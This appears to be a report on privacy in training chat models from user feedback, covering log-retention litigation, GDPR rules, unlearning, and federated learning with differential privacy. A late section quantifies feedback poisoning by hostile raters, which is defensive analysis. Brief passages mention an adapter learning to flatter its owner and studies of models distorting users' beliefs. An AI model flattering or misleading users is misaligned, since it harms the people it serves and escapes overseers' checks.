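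In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off a decision on whether to penalise the company.

The publishers filed a new motion for sanctions that July. They allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after the May 2025 order, including some already chosen for the sample. They say OpenAI had to replace about a million of the 20 million chats because of those deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs.

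Part of the complaint concerns the months before any order. American law requires a company to suspend routine deletion of relevant evidence once someone has sued it. The publishers therefore argue that OpenAI destroyed evidence, including chats that users had deleted themselves. A provider being sued can face accusations from litigants if it honours users' deletion requests and from users if it doesn't.

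OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to an August report (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether training on their articles was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that OpenAI relies on (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

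In the motion, the publishers say OpenAI stores logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They say it has compressed tens of billions of logs since the lawsuit began. OpenAI's engineer told the court that retrieving even 20 million would take considerable time and money. The publishers dispute his account, but a company may well keep a conversation for years and still find it too expensive to retrieve for training.

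### What the companies' terms allow

In a Stanford study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information, so comparing them can't fully show what the companies do.

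Until August 2025, Anthropic generally didn't train Claude on consumer conversations unless users submitted feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. It then asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether to allow training on their chats, and the setting was on by default. For those who left it on, Anthropic extended log retention from 30 days to five years. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that users reopened.

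Anthropic justified the longer period by saying that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that older data help it recognise patterns of misuse. For feedback, the second reason is stronger than the first, because reactions to a model from four years ago are off-policy data. At Meta, a reward model lost much of its accuracy on conversations collected only months after its training data.

The table lists the published terms for consumer accounts as of late 2025. The companies revise these terms often, and some details vary with the user's age and country.

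| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini app) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | Yes, after asking the user to review the setting | Yes, for adults | Yes |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Turn off the model-improvement setting | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | No general switch; people in the EU can file an objection |
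| Log retention with training allowed | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | No fixed period |
| Log retention with training refused | The same; 30 days for temporary chats | 30 days | Up to 72 hours | No separate period |
| Business customers | No training by default | No training by default | No training on Workspace chats without permission | Meta AI is mainly a consumer product |
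| Effect of pressing a thumb | May release the whole conversation, even with training off | Releases the whole conversation, for up to five years | May send recent chat content with the rating | Little, since training already covers chats |

The last row could surprise people. Someone who has opted out of training might spend an hour discussing a divorce with ChatGPT, then press thumbs-up in the same chat because it found a good recipe. Under OpenAI's terms, that click can make the earlier discussion available for training. A company has a technical reason to want the context, because a reply such as "Yes, the second one" means nothing without it, but the last few messages would often be enough.

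Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also skew the data. Users who opt out of training contribute only the conversations they rate, so the company gets their conversations mainly when they are unusually pleased or annoyed.

The exemption for business customers leaves another gap in the training data, as it does in GitHub's Copilot data. A law firm's chats may contain expert corrections that consumers rarely make, but the firm's contract normally keeps those chats out of training.

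### European rules on training from chats

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Removing the account name from a chat log is rarely enough to exempt it, because the text itself can identify the user. For example, someone who wants a shorter cover letter pastes in their name, their employers and perhaps the reason for a career gap.

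Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must say why it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If it collected chats only to answer questions, it can't simply decide later to train on them. It can state both purposes at the start or argue that training is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are connected, what users would expect, how sensitive the chats are and how training could affect the people in them.

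Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period. A company could justify keeping a complaint for six months if it needs that long to train and test an update, but the chance that old chats will be useful someday is a weak reason to keep them for five years.

A company also needs a legal basis for the training. One is consent, which must be informed, specific, freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A thumbs-up alone does not meet this standard. It shows that the person liked an answer, but not that they agree to training on everything they wrote earlier, unless the interface makes that clear before they click.

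The main alternative to asking permission is to rely on legitimate interest. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interest isn't outweighed by the rights of the people whose data it uses. Those people can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

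Chat logs make this legal basis harder to rely on for two reasons. First, users discuss their health, religion and sex lives, and the GDPR prohibits using such information unless an additional condition applies, such as explicit consent. Second, users discuss other people. Someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with a friend can opt out of having their chats used for training, but the friend doesn't know the chat exists.

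People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they have withdrawn consent. The company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. An American court order doesn't automatically count as such a requirement, which made the 2025 preservation order especially awkward for European chats. The later agreement released OpenAI from having to keep those chats.

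### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the request of Ireland's regulator. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training and gave developing a conversational assistant as an example. But it required a case-by-case assessment and set no threshold that a company could check in advance.

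The assessment has three steps. The company must first define a lawful interest that is real rather than speculative. It must then consider whether it could achieve the same result with less personal data. Finally, it must weigh the interest against the effects on people, including whether they could reasonably expect this use of their chats. Mentioning the use deep in a long privacy policy does little to create that expectation.

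The Board listed safeguards that can improve the balance, such as removing identifying details, letting people opt out without giving a reason, and leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it so that people can exercise their rights. That delay conflicts with fast retraining. If a chat company copied Cursor's five-hour cycle, several versions of the model would already have been trained on a conversation by the time the user objected the next morning. If it waited 30 days, users would have time to object, but the company might already have replaced the model that the feedback was about.

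In its opinion, the Board did not examine sensitive data or whether new uses of data are compatible with the purposes for which it was collected, and both issues are central to training on chats. In May 2025, a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users in Europe, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. Training on public posts is easier to justify than training on private conversations, because users chose to show the posts to strangers.

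In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. Another change would allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set if the company had tried to keep them out and removed what it found. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic way of identifying the person.

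In February 2026, the Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition. The European Parliament and the member states had not then adopted the package, so existing duties still applied. Even under the proposed text, a company could not ignore an objection to training on chats.

### What erasure means after training

Deleting a log from a database doesn't undo the changes that training on it has already made to a model. Those changes are spread over billions of parameters that many other conversations have also changed, so engineers can't find one person's share and subtract it.

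By the time a user asks for their data to be erased, their thumbs-up feedback may have changed the model's replies and so influenced logs that belong entirely to other people.

In practice, companies apply deletion only to future training. Anthropic's terms, for example, exclude deleted chats from later training, but the chats may remain in training that has already started and continue to influence finished models. This is partly consistent with the GDPR, under which withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but the GDPR doesn't settle whether the finished model still contains the person's data.

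Under the Board's opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining it through ordinary prompts, is insignificant. If training on a thousand rated emails has made a model slightly more formal, the model is unlikely to reveal anything about any one writer. The GDPR continues to apply, however, if the model can repeat a phone number from a chat, because it still holds personal data.

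The only sure way to remove a conversation's influence is to train the model again without it. Doing this after every request would be too expensive for a large model, but a company can leave out all the deleted chats when it next trains from an earlier version of the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a way to reduce the retraining, which is to divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. With 20 parts, a deletion means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But each model also learns from only that twentieth, which is a serious loss for a chat model.

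Other methods adjust the finished model so that it no longer produces a particular text. Still others filter the text from the model's answers, which leaves the information in the model. Tests can show that the usual prompts no longer retrieve the information, but they can't cover every prompt.

Removing names from logs can also make erasure harder. Cutting the link between a rated conversation and an account protects the user from casual inspection, but if the user later asks the company to delete that conversation, the company may be unable to find it. Keeping the link would solve this but would make a leak more damaging.

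The Board noted that when the training itself broke the law, regulators could order a company to erase a dataset or the model trained on it. In the United States, a 2021 Federal Trade Commission settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. These remedies are for unlawful training, and neither gives a person who once agreed to share a chat an ordinary right to have the whole model destroyed.

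### Outcomes that arrive too late

Keeping logs for only a short time limits what a company can learn, even from the users most willing to give feedback. Suppose a chat model helps 20,000 people write cover letters, half in a polished style and half in a plain one. Some of them come back by day 60 to say they got an interview.

| | Polished style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased on the first day | 70% | 60% |
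| Interview by day 30 | 20% | 10% |
| Interview by day 60 | 30% | 40% |

If the company keeps logs for 60 days, it can match each interview with the letter that led to it, and it finds that the plain style does better. If it deletes them after 30 days, it sees only the first two rows, which both favour the polished style. It may still hear of all 7,000 interviews by day 60, but it can't tell which style produced the 4,000 that came after the deletion.

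The company could keep a short record of the style and the date instead of the conversation. It would still need an identifier to match that record with someone's return on day 60, so the record would remain personal data. It could also give each person the same style for the whole period and compare totals for the two groups. The company would then learn which style worked better, but not which sentence in a particular letter had put an employer off.

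A five-year retention limit would solve the timing problem for Claude users who allow training. It wouldn't help with users who refuse, whose outcomes may differ from those of users who allow it.

### Logs from people who agree to share them

Consent changes the sample as well as its size. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of users allow training and 80% of them are satisfied, while only 60% of the others are. The true rate is:

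$$0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.6=0.68$$

Satisfaction in the logs available for training is 80%, 12 points above the true overall rate. From the logs alone, the company can conclude only that overall satisfaction is between 32%, if nobody in the missing group is satisfied, and 92%, if everyone is.

Differences between users who share their chats and those who don't can also make an update look like an improvement when overall satisfaction has fallen. If 40% of users share their chats, and an update raises satisfaction from 80% to 84% among them but lowers it from 60% to 56% among the rest, the logs show a gain of four points. Satisfaction across all users has fallen from 68% to 67.2%.

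As with clicks on search results, weighting can correct for differences the company can observe, such as programmers agreeing to share their chats more often than other people. Weighting fails when the decision to share depends on something the company doesn't know, such as whether an earlier bad answer made the person distrust the company.

The default setting also affects this bias. Suppose training is on unless users turn it off, and 90% leave it on, made up of the original 40% and another 50% of users from the less satisfied group. The logs then show 69% satisfaction, close to the true figure. Collecting chats by default therefore produces more representative data than requiring users to opt in, but it gives the company less reason to believe that they wanted to share, because it includes people who never thought about the question. As with conversations that end in silence, a short survey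 of a random sample of users could help measure the bias without storing their chats.

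## Learning from feedback without a central store of conversations

A company that never collects readable conversations has no logs to leak or hand over to a court. Google has worked towards this with Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, which suggests the next word as someone types. The word they type next shows whether the suggestion was right, so every sentence supplies feedback. Gboard's models are far smaller than chat models, but Google has published how it trains them.

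### How phones train a shared model

In federated learning, many devices train one model without sending their raw data to a server. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the version that Gboard used at the time. Training took place in rounds:

1. The server sent the current model to several thousand phones that were charging and connected to an unmetered network.
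2. Each phone trained its copy on text its owner had typed.
3. The phone subtracted the old model's numbers from the new ones and sent the server the difference, called an update.
4. The server averaged the updates and used the average to change the shared model.

If the updates from three phones change a number by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, the average change is +0.2. Gboard's models typically went through a thousand or more rounds of averaging.

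The text stays on the phone, but the update the phone sends can reveal which words someone used, because a next-word model has separate parameters for each word in its vocabulary. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, recovered typed words with high accuracy from updates to Gboard's next-word model, and could also reconstruct the sentences. Adding noise on each phone did not stop their attack.

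Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, two phones agree on a random number, then one adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together. Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the finished model memorizes. If one person often types their home address, the model may learn to complete it for others.

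### Differential privacy and the cost for rare reactions

Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one record. A randomised computation M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. A nonzero δ allows a small exception to this limit. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes ε = 1 as strong and ε = 10 as reasonable when δ is small. At ε = 10 the ratio can reach about 22,000, so the formula alone guarantees little privacy, although actual leakage may be much lower than this worst case.

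Randomised response is a simple way to meet the definition. Suppose each phone reports whether its owner put a heart on a reply. It sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.73 for ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. If 0.1% of replies get hearts, as at Meta AI, a report of a heart raises the chance that the owner left one from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

The company knows how often reports are false, so it can still estimate the true rate from r, the share of phones that report a heart:

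$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{r-0.269}{0.462}$$

A million reports would contain about 730 real hearts and 269,000 false ones. Random variation in the false reports gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. To have an even chance of detecting a 28% rise, like the one Meta measured, a company would need about 90 million reports per group. An 80% chance would take about 185 million per group, compared with about 230,000 without the noise.

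A company that held the true answers could instead add noise once, to the total. If each person can contribute at most one heart, ε = 1 requires noise that typically changes a count of 1,000 by only one or two. The drawback is that someone has to hold the data. Secure aggregation avoids this by letting a server add noise to a total without seeing what each phone contributed.

### Protecting one message or one person

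The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If someone discusses a divorce in 20 conversations, protecting each conversation separately may not hide the divorce, because removing one leaves 19 others. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) state the general rule in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*: changing k records weakens the limit from e^ε to e^(kε), and δ grows too. With ε = 1 and 20 conversations, the limit on the ratio is about 485 million.

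User-level privacy treats everything from one person as a single record. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* why randomised response works badly under this standard. To protect someone who gives 20 ratings, it must divide the privacy budget ε among the ratings, so each report has only a 51% chance of being true. The standard error on a million such reports rises to about two percentage points. In their analysis, collecting more ratings from the same people makes this method less accurate. Their alternative averages each person's effect on the model before adding noise.

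### What Gboard achieved

Gboard applied its privacy protection to each device as a whole. Each phone shrank any update that exceeded a fixed limit, a step called clipping, and the server added noise seven times as large as that limit. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round, so changes shared by many phones were still detectable despite the noise. A timer also kept each phone from taking part again for two to six days. For one Spanish model, no phone took part more than three times in 1,900 rounds.

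By 2023, Google had launched more than 20 models with these guarantees. The table shows live results for the next-word models, relative to the models they replaced:

| Language | Previous model | Change in accuracy | Change in how often people chose a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, British English, French, Italian, European Portuguese | Simple model based on word sequences | +7.7% to +12.5% | +3.3% to +8.3% |
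| US English, Brazilian Portuguese, Indian English | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.1% to +0.4% | −0.4% to +0.2% |
| Spanish (Spain) | Neural network with weaker privacy | +0.5% to +0.6% | +0.3% |

The large European gains came mainly from replacing an older kind of model, so the second row is better evidence of how much protecting privacy hurts performance. It shows almost no loss. In one test, pretraining on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of training on private data.

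For a second family of models, which rank possible words during typing, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6. That is reasonable but not strong by Xu's standard. The guarantee also applies to each device separately, so it is weaker for someone who types on two phones.

### From phones to secure hardware

Google has since moved some of this training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to hide data even from the people who operate the machine. Google publishes the programs, and each phone checks that they are in a public log before uploading anything.

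In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model trained this way matched the existing English model on typing speed and corrections. Its privacy budget, a total limit on privacy loss measured on a scale related to ε, was about a third as large. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The new system also uses data from more people. The old one took 38 days to train a Japanese model and included 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. It favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

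However, the raw data now leave the phone, so users have to trust the hardware, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known security limitations. The decryption keys also expire, which works like a limit on log retention. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the company has 24 days left for training.

Google uses related technology to count things without training a model. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced a way to learn which new words people type while showing engineers only the totals. InfoQ (2025) reports that Gboard uses it for more than 900 languages, instead of a method that added noise on each phone.

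### Private preference training

The problem is harder for chat models because they are larger and their ratings are scarcer. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) made the usual training process private by clipping the effect of every example and adding noise at each stage: fine-tuning on examples, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

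They tested this on three sizes of GPT-2, an old, small language model. When the task was to write positive film reviews, the largest private model scored 3.20 with ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best model trained without privacy. The gap was wider when the models learned from people's preferences between summaries. The best private model scored 1.06 with ε = 4, and the best one trained without privacy scored 1.76. With ε = 1, all three models scored lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

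Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only to the reward model. Anything a company later computes from that model is equally private, as long as the computation doesn't reuse the ratings the model was trained on. Any private prompts used to train the chat model would still need their own protection.

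Another way to reduce the noise is to protect less of the data. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, first protected whole records, including the prompt and both replies. Even with a weak guarantee of ε = 16, the trained model favoured the human-preferred reply only 55% of the time, compared with 64% without privacy. They then protected only the choice between the replies. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies changes a training step along a single direction, so they needed to add noise only in that direction, rather than across all of the model's billions of parameters. With a stronger guarantee of ε = 1, accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 64.8% without privacy, and the method worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

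Hiding only the ratings works well for annotators who rate replies to public prompts. It does much less for users of a chat product, whose prompts are often the most sensitive part of the data. For example, hiding whether someone liked a rewritten cover letter doesn't protect the employment history in it.

Protecting privacy hurts performance less in some tasks where software can check the answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and protected each problem with ε = 8. On two tests, the private model kept 85% and 90% of the improvement that ordinary training produced. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, where there was more to gain, it kept only 45%.

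Frequent updates weaken the privacy guarantee. The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε values of every update that uses the same person's data. A company that copied Cursor's five-hour cycle would make 144 updates in 30 days. If each had ε = 0.1 and used new feedback from the same user, the total would be 14.4. More precise accounting can lower this total. A waiting period like Gboard's can too, but the company then learns less often from its most active users. Wu and colleagues left continuous training as an open problem.

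### Why phones can't train the largest models

The private Gboard models of 2023 had between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. Training needs roughly 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, according to *MobileFineTuner* (2025), while a typical phone had 4 to 16 gigabytes in total. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 1,600 gigabytes. Each phone would also have to download the model and send back an update of similar size.

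A phone can avoid much of this by leaving the main model unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that an iPhone 17 Pro could adapt a 3-billion-parameter model to a typical user on one battery charge. The adapter improved personalisation as much as one trained on a server, although heat roughly halved the phone's speed.

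An adapter that stays on a phone helps only the phone's owner. To improve the shared model, a company would have to combine adapters from many people, which brings back the problems of leakage and noise. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested federated training of a model with 7 billion parameters and found that KTO beat DPO on all their tests. KTO also suits this setting because it can learn from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

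Training on secure hardware avoids the phone's memory limit but has other limits. By September 2026, Google's new system had trained models with at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues write that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

### Training on invented examples

A company can also use private data to guide a model that writes artificial examples, and train on those examples. Apple sends numerical summaries of invented emails to phones whose owners have opted in. Each phone selects the summary closest to a sample of recent emails. Apple learns which invented emails phones choose most often, but not what any one phone chose.

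*POPri* (2025) goes further and uses such feedback to train the model that writes the examples. In its tests, this closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 10% for federated learning with differential privacy. Google uses a related approach to correct typing errors. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a large model write examples of errors, then gave more weight to those that seemed most useful in the real product.

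Invented emails can show what people write about, but not whether they liked a reply. A chat company could have phones choose between invented complaints in the same way. The company would learn the most common complaints first, while a serious but rare one could get too few votes to stand out from the noise.

### What one hostile rater can do

User-level privacy also limits feedback poisoning, because no single person's data, including an attacker's, can change the model much. The limit weakens as the attacker adds accounts, by the same rule that applies to multiple records. With ε = 1, ten accounts raise the maximum ratio from 2.7 to about 22,000.

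With Gboard's settings, seven phones that all pushed the model in one direction could match the typical noise in that direction. An attacker would need about 4,400 phones to have seven in each of 1,900 rounds, if each phone is allowed three turns. The timer therefore greatly increases the number of phones needed for a sustained attack, but it doesn't stop someone who controls thousands of accounts.

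These limits work only if attackers can't bypass them. In the 2023 system, phones did their own clipping, so someone who tampered with the software could send an oversized update, and secure aggregation prevented the server from inspecting it. The newer system trains inside secure hardware, where a user can upload false data but can't skip the clipping.

Randomised response can make an attack stronger. Because the formula corrects for false reports, a phone that always reports a heart adds about 1.6 hearts to the estimated total. A thousand such phones among a million would raise the estimated rate from 0.1% to about 0.26%, compared with 0.2% without the added noise.

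### Audits and small groups

The features that protect users also make it harder to find out whether a model harms them. Suppose 30 people complain that a chat model misunderstands their dialect. If analysts ask only about that complaint, with a privacy budget of ε = 1, the typical noise is one or two, so they can still detect the problem. But if they don't know what to look for and spread the same budget over 100 overlapping questions, the typical noise on each answer is about 140, which is too much to detect 30 complaints.

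Noise can also hide small groups of users during training. If one phone in a thousand belongs to a dialect speaker, a round of 6,500 phones includes six or seven of them, and their combined influence is slightly smaller than the noise. They can still affect the model over many rounds if their updates agree, but so can a small group of attackers, and the server can't read the messages to tell the two groups apart. Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose a user-level method that removes outliers so that it needs less noise, but this could also remove people whom the model serves unusually badly.

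Many of the best ways to detect harm require actual conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude chats to find cases where the model might distort users' beliefs, and OpenAI replays old conversations to test new models. Neither would be possible if the conversations had stayed on people's phones. An adapter could also learn to flatter its owner without the company knowing.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system, already in use at Google, in which a language model summarises data inside protected hardware and analysts receive only differentially private totals. A chat company could use such a system to count replies that encourage a harmful habit. Outsiders could read the published program and check what it does with the data, which they can't do with an ordinary company database.

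However, the phone approves a fixed set of programs before it uploads anything, so if people discover a new kind of harm in June, investigators can't run a new test on conversations uploaded in May. They can publish a new program and collect fresh data, but by then the company may have replaced the model. A company could also ask some users to let auditors read their conversations, but people in distress might be the least likely to agree.
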